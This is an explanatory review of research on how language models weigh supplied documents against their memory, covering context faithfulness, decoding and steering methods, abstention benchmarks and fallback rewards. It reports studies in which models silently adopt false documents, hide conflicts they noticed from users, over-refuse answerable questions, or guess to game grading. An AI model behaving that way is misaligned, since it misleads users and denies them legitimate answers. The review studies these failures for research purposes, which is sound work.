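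*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argued that swapping names in a passage to contradict a model's memory makes the text too incoherent to believe. One of the paper's own swaps produced a sentence saying that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM 2 mostly stuck to their remembered answers when they read such passages. The researchers then had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting an answer that contradicted the model's memory. They measured the memorization ratio, which is the share of remembered answers among all answers that matched either the model's memory or the passages. When models saw only two of the fluent passages, the ratio on PopQA, a set of trivia questions, was 3.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 8.9 per cent for GPT-4.

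Xie and colleagues tried both kinds of text on the same models, so their results are good evidence that coherence matters. Coherence may not explain the whole difference from the 2021 study, which used much older models trained for a single task. Following the text was also sometimes the right choice in Xie's study, since the passage gave the true answer whenever the model had remembered a false one.

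The amended section 574b doesn't quite match either experiment. It is a coherent official text, but it is also the old section with one word replaced, and Longpre and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to create conflicts between source and memory.

### Several texts at once

Models were much more likely to keep their remembered answer when at least one of the texts supported it. GPT-4's memorization ratio was 65.4 per cent with one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, and still 50.3 per cent with one supporting and two contradicting. Xie and colleagues call this tendency *confirmation bias*. It was stronger for popular subjects, and GPT-4's ratio reached 80 per cent on the most popular ones.

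Features with no bearing on the truth also affected the outcome. PaLM 2's ratio was 38.6 per cent when the passage that agreed with its memory came first and 72.2 per cent when the opposing passage did. When the researchers cut the passage supporting the opposing answer down to the bare answer, ChatGPT's rate of accepting that answer fell from 56.7 to 18.8 per cent. The same cut to the passage that agreed with its memory made almost no difference.

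A web search on section 574b could easily combine all of these disadvantages. It might return three long commentaries on the old rule and one short sentence with the new one. A retrieval system that removes every version not in force on the relevant date avoids this conflict between the old and new rules, which may be part of the reason the date filter helped so much in the German tests.

Memory still has some influence on a model's answers when every source contradicts it. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) gave question-answering models many passages and changed the answer in every one, but the memorization ratio was still 2 to 15 per cent.

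### What changes after a model has answered

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that many apparent contradictions in this research come from comparing different situations. In the first regime, the model reads a text that contradicts it. In the second, its own answer is also an option. In the third, the task specifies whether to use the text or memory. The study tested five models on 450 PopQA questions, split equally among obscure, moderately known and famous subjects according to their Wikipedia page views.

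The contradicting text was a single confident sentence containing a false answer. One such sentence named John Farrow, a film director who died decades before the television series *Breaking Bad* began, as its director. The models saw these sentences under several conditions:

- *Alone.* The sentence comes just before the question.
- *Reminder.* The same message also tells the model what it answered earlier.
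- *Commitment.* The model's earlier answer appears as its own turn in the conversation. The user then writes that a new source disagrees, gives the sentence and repeats the question.
- *Instruction.* On 100 of the questions, the prompt tells the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge because the document may contain errors.

The table shows the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

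| Model | Alone | Reminder | Commitment, all | Commitment, obscure subjects | Commitment, famous subjects | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
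| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Four of the five models almost always followed the sentence when it appeared alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 resisted it more after they had committed to an answer, mainly on famous subjects. Reminding these two models of the earlier answer had much less effect than a real earlier turn. DeepSeek V3 scored low after committing to an answer partly because a quarter of its answers took neither side.

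In a statistical model of the commitment condition, the odds that a model followed the sentence fell by 31 to 40 per cent with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the subject's page views. The effect was doubtful for Gemini. The number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry made no difference, unlike in *DYNAMICQA*, perhaps because most PopQA facts never change.

The instruction in the prompt had by far the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document in only 6 to 12 per cent of cases, even though it still contained the false sentence. Gemini can therefore disregard a document's claim, but it does so only when instructed to.

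Several things make these numbers hard to interpret. Without any text, the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so some of the apparent deference came from models that had no good answer of their own. The models probably resisted more on famous subjects partly because they had learned more about them. The commitment condition also told the model outright that a source disagreed, which could have made it less likely to accept the source even without the earlier answer.

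The paper also misreports some numbers. It credits Longpre and colleagues with a finding that models kept their remembered answer 47 per cent of the time, a figure that isn't in their paper. Its discussion section gives 94.6 per cent as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but in the results this is the rate for obscure ones.

### Asking before reconstructing

The commitment results suggest that a model should ask for the source before it writes its own version of the text. If it first tells the tenant that section 574b requires a signed letter, that claim becomes part of the conversation. When he pastes in the amended sentence, the model may defend its earlier answer, especially if its training data contains more about the old rule.

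The experiment supports this inference only indirectly. It paired trivia questions with false sentences, so a model that resisted the sentences was usually right. A model might treat a genuine statute quite differently from a stray claim about a television director. Augenstein reports that artificial texts exaggerate how often models reject what they read, and that conflicts are rare in the documents real searches retrieve.

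It is also unclear whether a provisional answer, such as the advice to send a signed letter for now, does the same harm. Jeripity Venkata notes that the study didn't test hedged commitments. Until someone tests them, it is safer to recommend the cautious action without claiming to know what the section says.

If the model has already given an answer, the user can tell it to answer only from the pasted text. The trivia results suggest that it will nearly always comply, but it will be just as likely to do so when the pasted text is the wrong version.

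### Telling a model that a function is gone

The evidence on code is older and comes from small models. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve short Python exercises. They then picked a function from each solution, told the model it had been removed, and set the exercise again. In some prompts the function had been removed from the latest version of Python, and in others from an imaginary language similar to Python. A second test also named a replacement that worked identically, and a third removed an operator, such as a plus sign, instead of a function.

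The table shows the percentage of solutions that still used the removed item. For the test with a replacement, the percentage includes only solutions that used the old function and not the new one.

| Model | Function removed | Function removed, replacement named | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 94.9 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 84.4 | 75.8 | 91.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.6 | 52.2 | 89.4 |

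When the notice named a replacement, the 8B model was more likely to drop the old function. It used only the new function in 25.7 per cent of its solutions and both functions in another 13.8 per cent. Just over half of the solutions that used only the new function worked, so 14.1 per cent of all its solutions followed the notice and worked, the same share as when the notice didn't name a replacement.

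These failures are partly understandable, since Python hadn't removed any of the functions and a release without a basic operator is hard to imagine. But a user who says a function is unavailable expects the model to avoid it. The results are weak evidence about current coding models, which are far larger. In 2025, though, models such as GPT-4.1 still solved more problems in *GitChameleon 2.0* when they had the documentation for the release.

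The same study tested models on world capitals, where the larger ones were less likely to repeat a false answer from the prompt. After a sentence that gave a false capital, the 1B model repeated it 47.7 per cent of the time and the 8B model only 0.5 per cent. Presenting the claim as news, for instance by writing that a city had just become the capital, raised the 8B model's rate only to 2.4 per cent and lowered the 1B model's to 4.3 per cent. On Olympic medallists, where the models' memory was weaker, even the 8B model repeated most of the false answers.

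Bae and colleagues also trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether its answer came from memory or from the prompt. They trained a separate probe for each layer, using the activations at the first word of the answer. Within one subject area, the probes in the later layers scored 95 to 99 per cent on the factual questions and almost 100 per cent on code.

A probe trained on the factual questions was usually close to 50 per cent accurate on code, which is what guessing would achieve. Its best result was 80.7 per cent, at layer 20 of the 8B model, but accuracy fell back to 50 per cent two layers later. At one layer of the 3B model, it was only 28 per cent. A developer would have to test the probe on code to find out which layer to read.

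Even the near-perfect scores may not mean that the probes detected which source the model was about to use. The study lists its probe data by whether the statement in the prompt was conflicting or true, so a probe could have scored well just by recognising the wording of a conflicting statement.

### How much depends on the wording

Fouilhé and colleagues tested how stable a model's preference between the prompt and its memory is, using 31 open-weight models from four families, the largest with 32 billion parameters. The basic prompt stated, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for Poland's capital. Other prompts covered sports, authors, companies and official languages.

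Larger models relied more on memory overall, as in the 2021 study, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and use of the remembered answer. This is partly because small models remembered less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any author correctly without help, so they had no remembered author to give instead of the source's. Models also tended to rely on memory for facts about countries that people write about often, but this pattern was clear in only 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

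Training a raw model to be an assistant had no consistent effect on how much it used its memory. After this training, the Qwen3 models used their memory 12.7 points less on average, while the instruction-following versions of Ministral 3 used theirs 20.9 points more.

The phrasing of the question had the largest effect. With the basic question, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. With the same false statement but a prompt ending in "Of course, the capital of [country] is" for the model to complete, it gave the remembered capital 95 per cent of the time. A score from a single prompt is therefore very weak evidence of how a model will treat a source in general.

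All 31 models gave the false answer more often when a fluent passage of about 120 tokens supported it than when a bare statement did, with a median gain of 19 points. Putting a list of other countries' capitals between the statement and the question generally made the Pythia models give the false answer less often. Long statutes and configuration files also contain many entries that resemble the one in question, which is some reason to ask the user to paste only the relevant part. However, the experiment used raw text without the usual chat format and limited answers to ten tokens, which is far from how people use these models.

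### Memory heads and context heads

Some researchers have looked inside the model for the parts that determine whether it gives the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. A model's attention mechanism consists of many units called *heads*, each of which carries information from some parts of the input to others. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified *memory heads*, which push the model towards the remembered answer, and *in-context heads*, which push it towards the one in the prompt. Turning down a single memory head switched more than 80 per cent of the answers to the one in the prompt.

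In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J handle a conflict between the prompt and memory. They disabled parts of the network one at a time and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Suppose the prompt states that the capital of France is Rome, then asks for the capital. The early layers add stored information about the words in the prompt. Attention heads then carry the question to the last position, where the model will produce its answer. In the later layers, memory heads bring in "Paris" from what the model learned in training, and context heads bring in "Rome" from the prompt. The conflict arises as the two signals merge.

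When the prompt contained both a true statement and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true answer 97.6 per cent of the time. It copied the answer from the statement that agreed with its memory instead of retrieving it from memory directly. This may explain the confirmation bias that Xie and colleagues observed.

Fouilhé and colleagues found similar timing in newer models, where one answer became clearly favored only in the second half of the network. But they also report that *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) found that memory heads and context heads switched roles after slight changes in the degree of conflict. A developer therefore can't assume that a head identified using questions about capital cities will play the same role when the model reads a statute.

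### Following the wrong document

A model that always follows the supplied text will follow it even when it is wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues at the company Faculty AI studied this in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (November 2026). They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B on exam questions in psychology, economics and health. They kept only the 86 questions that every model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the result. For each question, a language model wrote a document arguing for a plausible wrong answer.

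In a multiple-choice test, the models usually chose the document's answer. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call *silent adoption*, in which the model follows the document without any sign of noticing a problem. Gemini and the two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, often noticed the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own knowledge most often.

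The researchers then gave the models realistic tasks based on the same documents, from updating personal notes to drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often than the others, particularly when the stakes were high. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. The remaining three were about as willing to use a false document for a public leaflet as for a private note.

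The tested models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to question. They occasionally flagged correct documents too. Language models did the scoring, including the plausibility ratings.

These documents were false rather than out of date. An outdated statute is probably harder to catch because it is a real official text that was once correct. The closest evidence is the test by Shah and colleagues, in which models that relied on an incomplete record accepted citations of standards that had been replaced.

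When a model's memory of a versioned artifact conflicts with the text a user supplies, the conflict suggests that they come from different versions, so the model should not automatically trust either. If the tenant pastes in a sentence requiring written form and the model remembers a requirement for text form, it should point out the difference and ask where the sentence came from and what date it applies to. If he confirms that the sentence was in force on the day he emailed, the model should follow it.

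That clue is missing when the model's memory and the document are out of date in the same way. If the tenant pastes in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, which has the old wording, and the model also remembers the old rule, it will probably tell him with confidence that his email was invalid. The model needs to check the date of a supplied text even when the text matches its memory.

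## Methods for keeping a model to the supplied source

Once the tenant has confirmed that the sentence he pasted was in force on the day he emailed, the model should answer from that sentence, even if it conflicts with most of what the model learned about section 574b. Developers can encourage this by improving the prompt, adjusting the scores the model uses to pick each word, altering its internal activations, or retraining it.

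*ContextFocus* (Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) compares all four approaches on ConFiQA, a set of questions paired with texts in which researchers have altered some facts. In one text, the official language of France is Irish, and a model scores a point if its answer matches the text. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B followed the text. The first percentage in each cell is without a special prompt, and the second is with one.

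| Method | Single-step questions | Multi-step, one altered fact | Multi-step, several altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 / 70.4 | 30.2 / 36.9 | 12.5 / 30.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 35.5 / 69.7 | 34.1 / 41.9 | 14.8 / 36.6 |
| Steering | 70.9 / 77.5 | 54.5 / 48.9 | 53.3 / 48.6 |
| Preference training | 58.4 / 81.1 | 57.5 / 59.8 | 46.3 / 59.1 |

The steering method is the team's own, and the model is small by current standards.

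### Prompting

The special prompt tells the model to answer from the text and presents the text as somebody's opinion, so the question becomes what that person thinks. On single-step questions, it doubled the score and was about as effective as steering. It helped much less when the model had to combine an altered fact with others. Prompting works with any model, including closed ones, and adds very little to the running cost.

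For simple questions, telling a current model to use only the document may be enough. In Jeripity Venkata's trivia test, models almost always complied with that instruction. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models overrode explicit instructions in favour of familiar patterns. The same could happen with an old statute, because it is a very familiar pattern.

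A developer can also ask the model to quote the relevant passage before it answers. If a model answering the tenant's question first has to copy out the words "in Textform", it is less likely to say that a signature is required. If it can't find a sentence to quote, the text may not cover the point. A text search can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source, but not that the source is the right version.

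The closest measurements of this technique come from checking legal citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) used a prompt that told models to check whether quoted words appeared on the cited page, and not to claim that a page "expressly states" something unless it did. On hard cases, recall rose by 10 to 28 percentage points in one dataset and 6.5 to 35.5 in another. The prompt also included a new worked example, so the gains can't all be attributed to the quotation check. GPT-5 improved by 14.1 points on citations with a quotation and 10.5 on those without.

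*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) used the model's attention to locate the relevant passage, then pointed to it in the prompt. This improved answers by up to 9 per cent over ordinary prompting. The method requires access to the model's internals, whereas asking for a quotation doesn't.

### Context-aware decoding

A model derives its next-token probabilities from raw scores, called logits. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, calculates the scores twice, once with the supplied text and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

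new score = (1 + α) × score with the text − α × score without it

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose a developer pastes in the documentation for PyTorch 2.6, where `weights_only` is `True` by default, but the model remembers `False` from older releases. With invented scores for the two tokens, the calculation looks like this:

| | Score for `False` | Score for `True` | Probability of `True` |
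|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documentation | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5% |
| With the documentation | 2.5 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Context-aware, α = 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 68% |
| Context-aware, α = 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 88% |

The documentation moves the model towards `True`, but not far enough to change its answer. With α at 1, the method applies the same shift a second time. The score for `False` becomes 2 × 2.5 − 4 = 1, the score for `True` becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, and the model gives the documented default.

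Shi and colleagues used an α of 1 for knowledge conflicts. On NQ-Swap, a dataset made with the name-swapping method of Longpre and colleagues, LLaMA 30B's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. FLAN-T5 11B, which had been trained to follow instructions, already scored 73.0 per cent and gained only 4.1 points. It also lost 3 points on the unaltered questions.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) points out that the two calculations double the computing needed. The method also needs access to the scores, which many closed models don't expose.

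Later versions vary how strongly they favour the text. *AdaCAD* (2024) sets α at each token according to how far the two sets of probabilities differ. The contrastive method in the first table, from *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024), favours the text only on tokens where it detects a conflict. It barely improved Llama's score on single-step questions.

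Increasing the supplied text's influence on a model's answer does harm when the text is uninformative. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a model that knew the United States normalised relations with China on 1 January 1979. After reading a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, the model answered "1978", and it gave the same answer with three contrastive decoding methods. Even with ordinary decoding, distracting passages also led GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the passages.

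Tao and Agrawal add a gate that chooses between the model's scores with the supplied text and its scores without it. If the text barely changes the probabilities and the model is confident without it, the gate ignores the text. Otherwise it uses the scores with the text, or contrasts the two sets if those scores are indecisive. The gate raised the accuracy of the original contrastive method by 26 to 42 points on their controlled questions. It used the contrast for only 1 to 2 per cent of tokens, so most of the benefit came from choosing one set of scores.

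In the `torch.load` example, the gate would discard the documentation and wrongly answer `False`. The model is very confident without the text, and the two sets of probabilities differ by about 0.09 on the measure Tao and Agrawal use, well under their threshold of 0.3. A text may have little effect because it is irrelevant or because the model's memory is too strong, and the gate can't distinguish the two cases.

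### Steering the activations

To steer a model, researchers run it on pairs of prompts, such as a question alone and the same question with a text. They average the differences in its activations between the prompts in each pair, then add a multiple of that average to the activations while the model answers. This takes little extra computing, but it requires access to the activations.

In the first table, steering doubled Llama's score on single-step questions and quadrupled it on questions with several altered facts. Adding the special prompt lowered the steered model's scores on both kinds of multi-step question. Anand and colleagues also found that stronger steering made the writing noticeably worse and caused repetition.

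Results on code are much weaker. Bae and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 models follow a notice that Python had removed a function or operator. To steer the models, they took the average difference between activations with and without such a notice and kept the part that lined up with their probe. Steering corrected 10.5 per cent of the 8B model's solutions that had not followed the notice on one set of exercises, and 5.7 per cent on the other. A solution counted as corrected if it avoided the removed item, even if the new code didn't work.

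Bae and colleagues also steered the 8B model's code with a probe trained on factual questions. This succeeded 12.6 per cent of the time overall, but only 9.2 per cent when steering towards the notice. The abstract presents the 12.6 per cent as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table lists it as the plain success rate. The method would be of little use to a developer who wanted a coding model to respect release notes.

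Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a more widely useful direction in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* They learned it from short factual conflicts and applied it to four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Scores rose by 5 to 20 points on RGB, a test with deliberately false documents, but by only 1 to 2.5 points on CRAG, where the retrieved passages can be long, stale or only partly relevant. Real searches are more like CRAG than RGB, and none of the tasks involved writing code.

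When there was no text to follow, the same steering lowered accuracy by 8 to 15 points on questions that the model had answered perfectly from memory. A developer could avoid much of this loss by steering only when the user has supplied a source.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) intervenes more selectively, using an auxiliary network to break the model's activations into separate features. It then adjusts eight of these features in Gemma 2 9B and ten in Llama 3 8B. Settings derived from simple name swaps also improved faithfulness to more elaborate false texts.

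### Training on conflicts

Early training methods mixed altered and irrelevant texts into a model's training data. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) takes the same approach with a large dataset in which the names in each document have been swapped. Preference training instead gives the model two answers to the same question and adjusts its weights to favour one. In Context-DPO, the method in the first table, the preferred answer follows the text. With the special prompt added, Context-DPO scored highest in all three columns, but about two in five of its answers to multi-step questions still didn't follow the text.

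Training needs more data than steering. Anand and colleagues report 13,500 examples for Context-DPO, a training method, and about 1,500 for their steering method. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive approach for models that pass each token through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts. They retrain only the experts that use the supplied text most.

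A model trained only on examples where the supplied text is correct learns to follow any text. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that training only on misleading texts may teach a model to distrust all texts, so its method adds matched examples with correct and irrelevant ones. *Regime-Aware Peer Specialization for Robust RAG under Heterogeneous Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses five kinds of text: correct, deliberately false, self-contradictory, irrelevant and partly relevant. An accurate text from the wrong version, such as section 574b as it stood in 2024, doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

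*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* describes a further limit of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts. If a model never departs from its memory during training, it can't earn a reward for doing so.

Training for other purposes can make models less faithful. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that alignment training can lead models to override a document silently. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's judgement of the student's own output. The students gave better answers but responded less to changes in a document's decisive evidence. A developer could run the same kind of check with two versions of a statute, such as the old and new wording of section 574b. If the model's answer stays the same, it doesn't depend on the decisive words.

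### When the text doesn't contain the answer

If the tenant pastes in section 574, on hardship, but not section 574b, the supplied text doesn't settle whether an email is enough. If the model answers from memory, he will probably assume that the answer comes from the law he supplied. Context faithfulness therefore includes abstaining when the supplied text doesn't answer the question or covers a different version.

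*Sufficient Context*, by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), offers a way to define such gaps. A context is sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definitive answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because a system about to reply has no answer key to check against. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly classified whether the context was sufficient in 93 per cent of 115 difficult examples.

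Adding retrieved text made the models of the time abstain less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question without the text but on only 18.6 per cent with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent. Some of that fall is welcome because the text often contained the answer, but the models also gave many wrong answers when it didn't.

The models also correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions with insufficient context, sometimes by guessing between two options and sometimes by combining a fragment of the text with something they remembered. Refusing all these questions would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when to abstain, which raised accuracy on the questions it answered by 2 to 10 per cent. Fine-tuning models to say "I don't know" was less reliable, and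 they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

When a source has several versions, filling a gap from memory is riskier than one would expect from these figures. The model may complete a 2025 statute with a clause from the 2023 version, and the result will read as one consistent answer.

A model also needs to recognise what is wrong with a text. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RefusalBench* by taking questions that leading models could answer from a supplied text and introducing a defect. The defect could be an ambiguity, a contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail or a request for an opinion that facts can't settle. Some defects were mild enough that the model should still answer. For the rest, a refusal counted as correct only if the model gave the right reason.

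With a single passage, Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest, refusing correctly 73.0 per cent of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest at 47.4 per cent. In the single-passage test, GPT-4o missed only 4.3 per cent of the necessary refusals, but it also refused more than 60 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

Models often misidentified other defects as missing information. A model given two contradictory versions of a statute should ask which date applies, but if it classifies the problem as missing information, it will ask for more text.

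All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the defects were artificial. Extra reasoning improved Claude 4 Sonnet's refusals by less than one point. Preference training helped more. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 had 3.4 times the refusal accuracy it had with ordinary fine-tuning, but even the largest OLMo 2 model reached only 19.3 per cent.

A low rate of invention can also be misleading. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) reports that a prompt warning ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up led it to answer "Not mentioned" even when the evidence was there. A model that refuses every question would get a perfect faithfulness score on such a test.

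### Obeying the wrong text

The main objection to all these methods is that a model trained to follow its context will also follow a false or outdated one. The Faculty AI experiments with false documents showed that models already do this often, and making them more faithful to the context could make it worse. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues that existing methods set which source takes priority before the question is known. A large gap between the model's answers with and without a text shows that the text conflicts with the model's memory, but not which is wrong. Contrastive decoding can therefore favour the text most strongly when the text is false.

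Some benchmarks reward a model for following a supplied text even when it contradicts known facts. *FutureBench* (2026) notes that one task in FaithEval does this. ConFiQA does too. In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, a text credits John Williams with the score of *Titanic*. Llama replied that the composer was James Horner, not John Williams as in the text. This counted as a failure, although it would have alerted the user to the disagreement. After steering, the model answered "John Williams" without a warning.

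For trivia, it makes sense to let a model weigh the supplied text against what it knows. This doesn't work for a specific version of code, law or configuration, because what the model remembers of another version, however confidently, isn't evidence of what this one requires. If the text disagrees with the model's memory, that is only a reason to check which version the text belongs to.

None of the methods above makes that check. Joren and colleagues' test wouldn't catch the error either if the tenant asked only whether an email was enough, because the outdated section 574b contains a clear answer. The model or the software around it therefore has to establish the version first:

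| What the check shows | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| The text is the version asked about and covers the point | Follow it, even against memory, and quote the decisive words |
| The text is the right version but doesn't cover the point | Name the missing section or file and ask for it |
| The text belongs to another version | Point this out and ask for the right one |
| Nothing identifies the version | Ask for the date or release, or give an answer that is explicitly conditional on it |

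In the `torch.load` example, the model should compare the release number on the pasted page with the release installed in the developer's project. If both are 2.6, it should answer `True` even if its memory differs. If the page is for 2.5 but the project uses 2.6, the model should not use the page, and a method that made the model more faithful to the page would make the wrong answer more likely.

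Software can do part of this work before the model reads anything, as the date filter did in the German tests. A strict instruction to use only the supplied text is much safer after such a filter has run. Documentation for the right release can still contain mistakes, so if a default it gives differs from the installed package's, the agent should use the package's.

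## Training a model to ask for the source

Software can check a document's version before the model reads it, but in an ordinary chat the model itself usually has to detect that a document is missing. A prompt that describes when to abstain helps. Training could make models abstain more dependably, but the usual way of grading them teaches them to guess.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Suppose a developer asks for a default setting, and the model's best guess has a 10 per cent chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" or a request for the documentation earns 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best choice, however unlikely the model's best guess is to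 be right.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which has models repair software and checks whether the repair passes a set of tests. An agent that stops to ask which release the project uses gets the same score as one that breaks the program. Search tools don't remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still earn credit when a search fails to settle the question.

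Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, while "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty is nine points at a threshold of 0.9 and three at 0.75 (the paper gives two, which doesn't match its formula). Answering then raises the expected score only if the model's chance of being right is above t. The researchers want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little effect alongside all the tests that reward guessing.

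### A reward for falling back

Developers can build the same incentive into training by giving a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, where c is between 0 and 1. The fallback might be saying "I don't know", requesting a document or undoing a change to a file. If an attempt has probability p of success, its average reward is p, so the model should attempt the task only when p exceeds c. This scheme is equivalent to the confidence threshold on a different scale, with c equal to t.

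Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found that training with this reward can go badly wrong. In reinforcement learning, a model tries each task many times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more likely. Suppose a model can solve only 20 per cent of its tasks at first and a fallback earns 0.4. Falling back scores higher on average than trying, so it quickly becomes more common. Soon the model hardly ever succeeds, so training has almost no successes to reinforce. The researchers prove that the updates shrink towards zero as one outcome takes over.

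This happened in a simple maze, where an agent could head for a goal or walk to a safe square nearby. Every maze was solvable. With a reward of 0.4 for reaching the safe square, two standard training methods produced agents that went there every time after a few updates. The researchers then varied this reward for one of the methods. At 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it made some progress and then stalled, and at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards it gave up on the goal.

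Their alternative, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of P(success) falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training still pushes the model strongly to succeed more often. The other term discourages errors and treats successes and fallbacks alike.

An example shows the difference. Say a model tries a task 32 times, with 2 successes, 20 fallbacks and 10 errors, and c is 0.4. Under the ordinary reward, a success is worth 2.5 times as much as a fallback. GracefulRL gives each success a weight of 0.6/3 + 0.4/23, or about 0.217, and each fallback 0.4/23, or about 0.017, so a success is worth 12.5 times as much. (The 3 and the 23 are the number of successes and the number of non-errors, each with a smoothing constant of 1 added to stop rare successes from getting enormous weights.)

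Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems with five values of c. Each value had its own instruction in the prompt, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, switching the trained model from the first of these instructions to the last cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model solved at most 20.9 per cent of the problems when told to always attempt an answer, so it must have declined at least 73 per cent of them when told to avoid guesses.

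Ordinary training with c at 0.4 made a smaller Qwen3 model always abstain on its training problems. The researchers also tried tying the fallback reward to the model's current success rate, but the 4-billion-parameter model learned to fall back about 30 per cent of the time, then abruptly almost stopped.

The caution learned from maths carried over to other subjects to some extent. On AbstentionBench, the earlier collection of questions a model should decline, the GracefulRL model with the cautious instruction had an F1 score of 0.677, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen3 assistant of the same size. F1 measures how well a model declines these questions without declining others. The result is encouraging because a model that learns to ask for sources in one field should also do so in others.

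In the game Minesweeper, where the fallback was to avoid mines without finishing the board, GracefulRL cut errors from 17.0 to 6.0 per cent and even raised the success rate from 67.4 to 77.4 per cent. Models trained without a fallback reward made most of their errors late in the game, when they were unlikely to finish and so had nothing to lose from a risky move. A coding agent near the end of a failing task may have the same incentive to guess a parameter, but the researchers didn't test coding agents or long tasks.

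### A softer rule than the threshold

GracefulRL's objective doesn't lead to quite the same behaviour as the simple threshold. Arora and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but it follows from their formula. Take a single task on which an attempt succeeds with probability p, and let a be the probability that the model makes an attempt. It then succeeds with probability ap and makes an error with probability a(1 − p). Ignoring the smoothing constant, the objective is:

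(1 − c) log(ap) + c log(1 − a(1 − p))

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives (1 − c)/a = c(1 − p)/(1 − a(1 − p)), which simplifies to a(1 − p) = 1 − c. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the best choice is:

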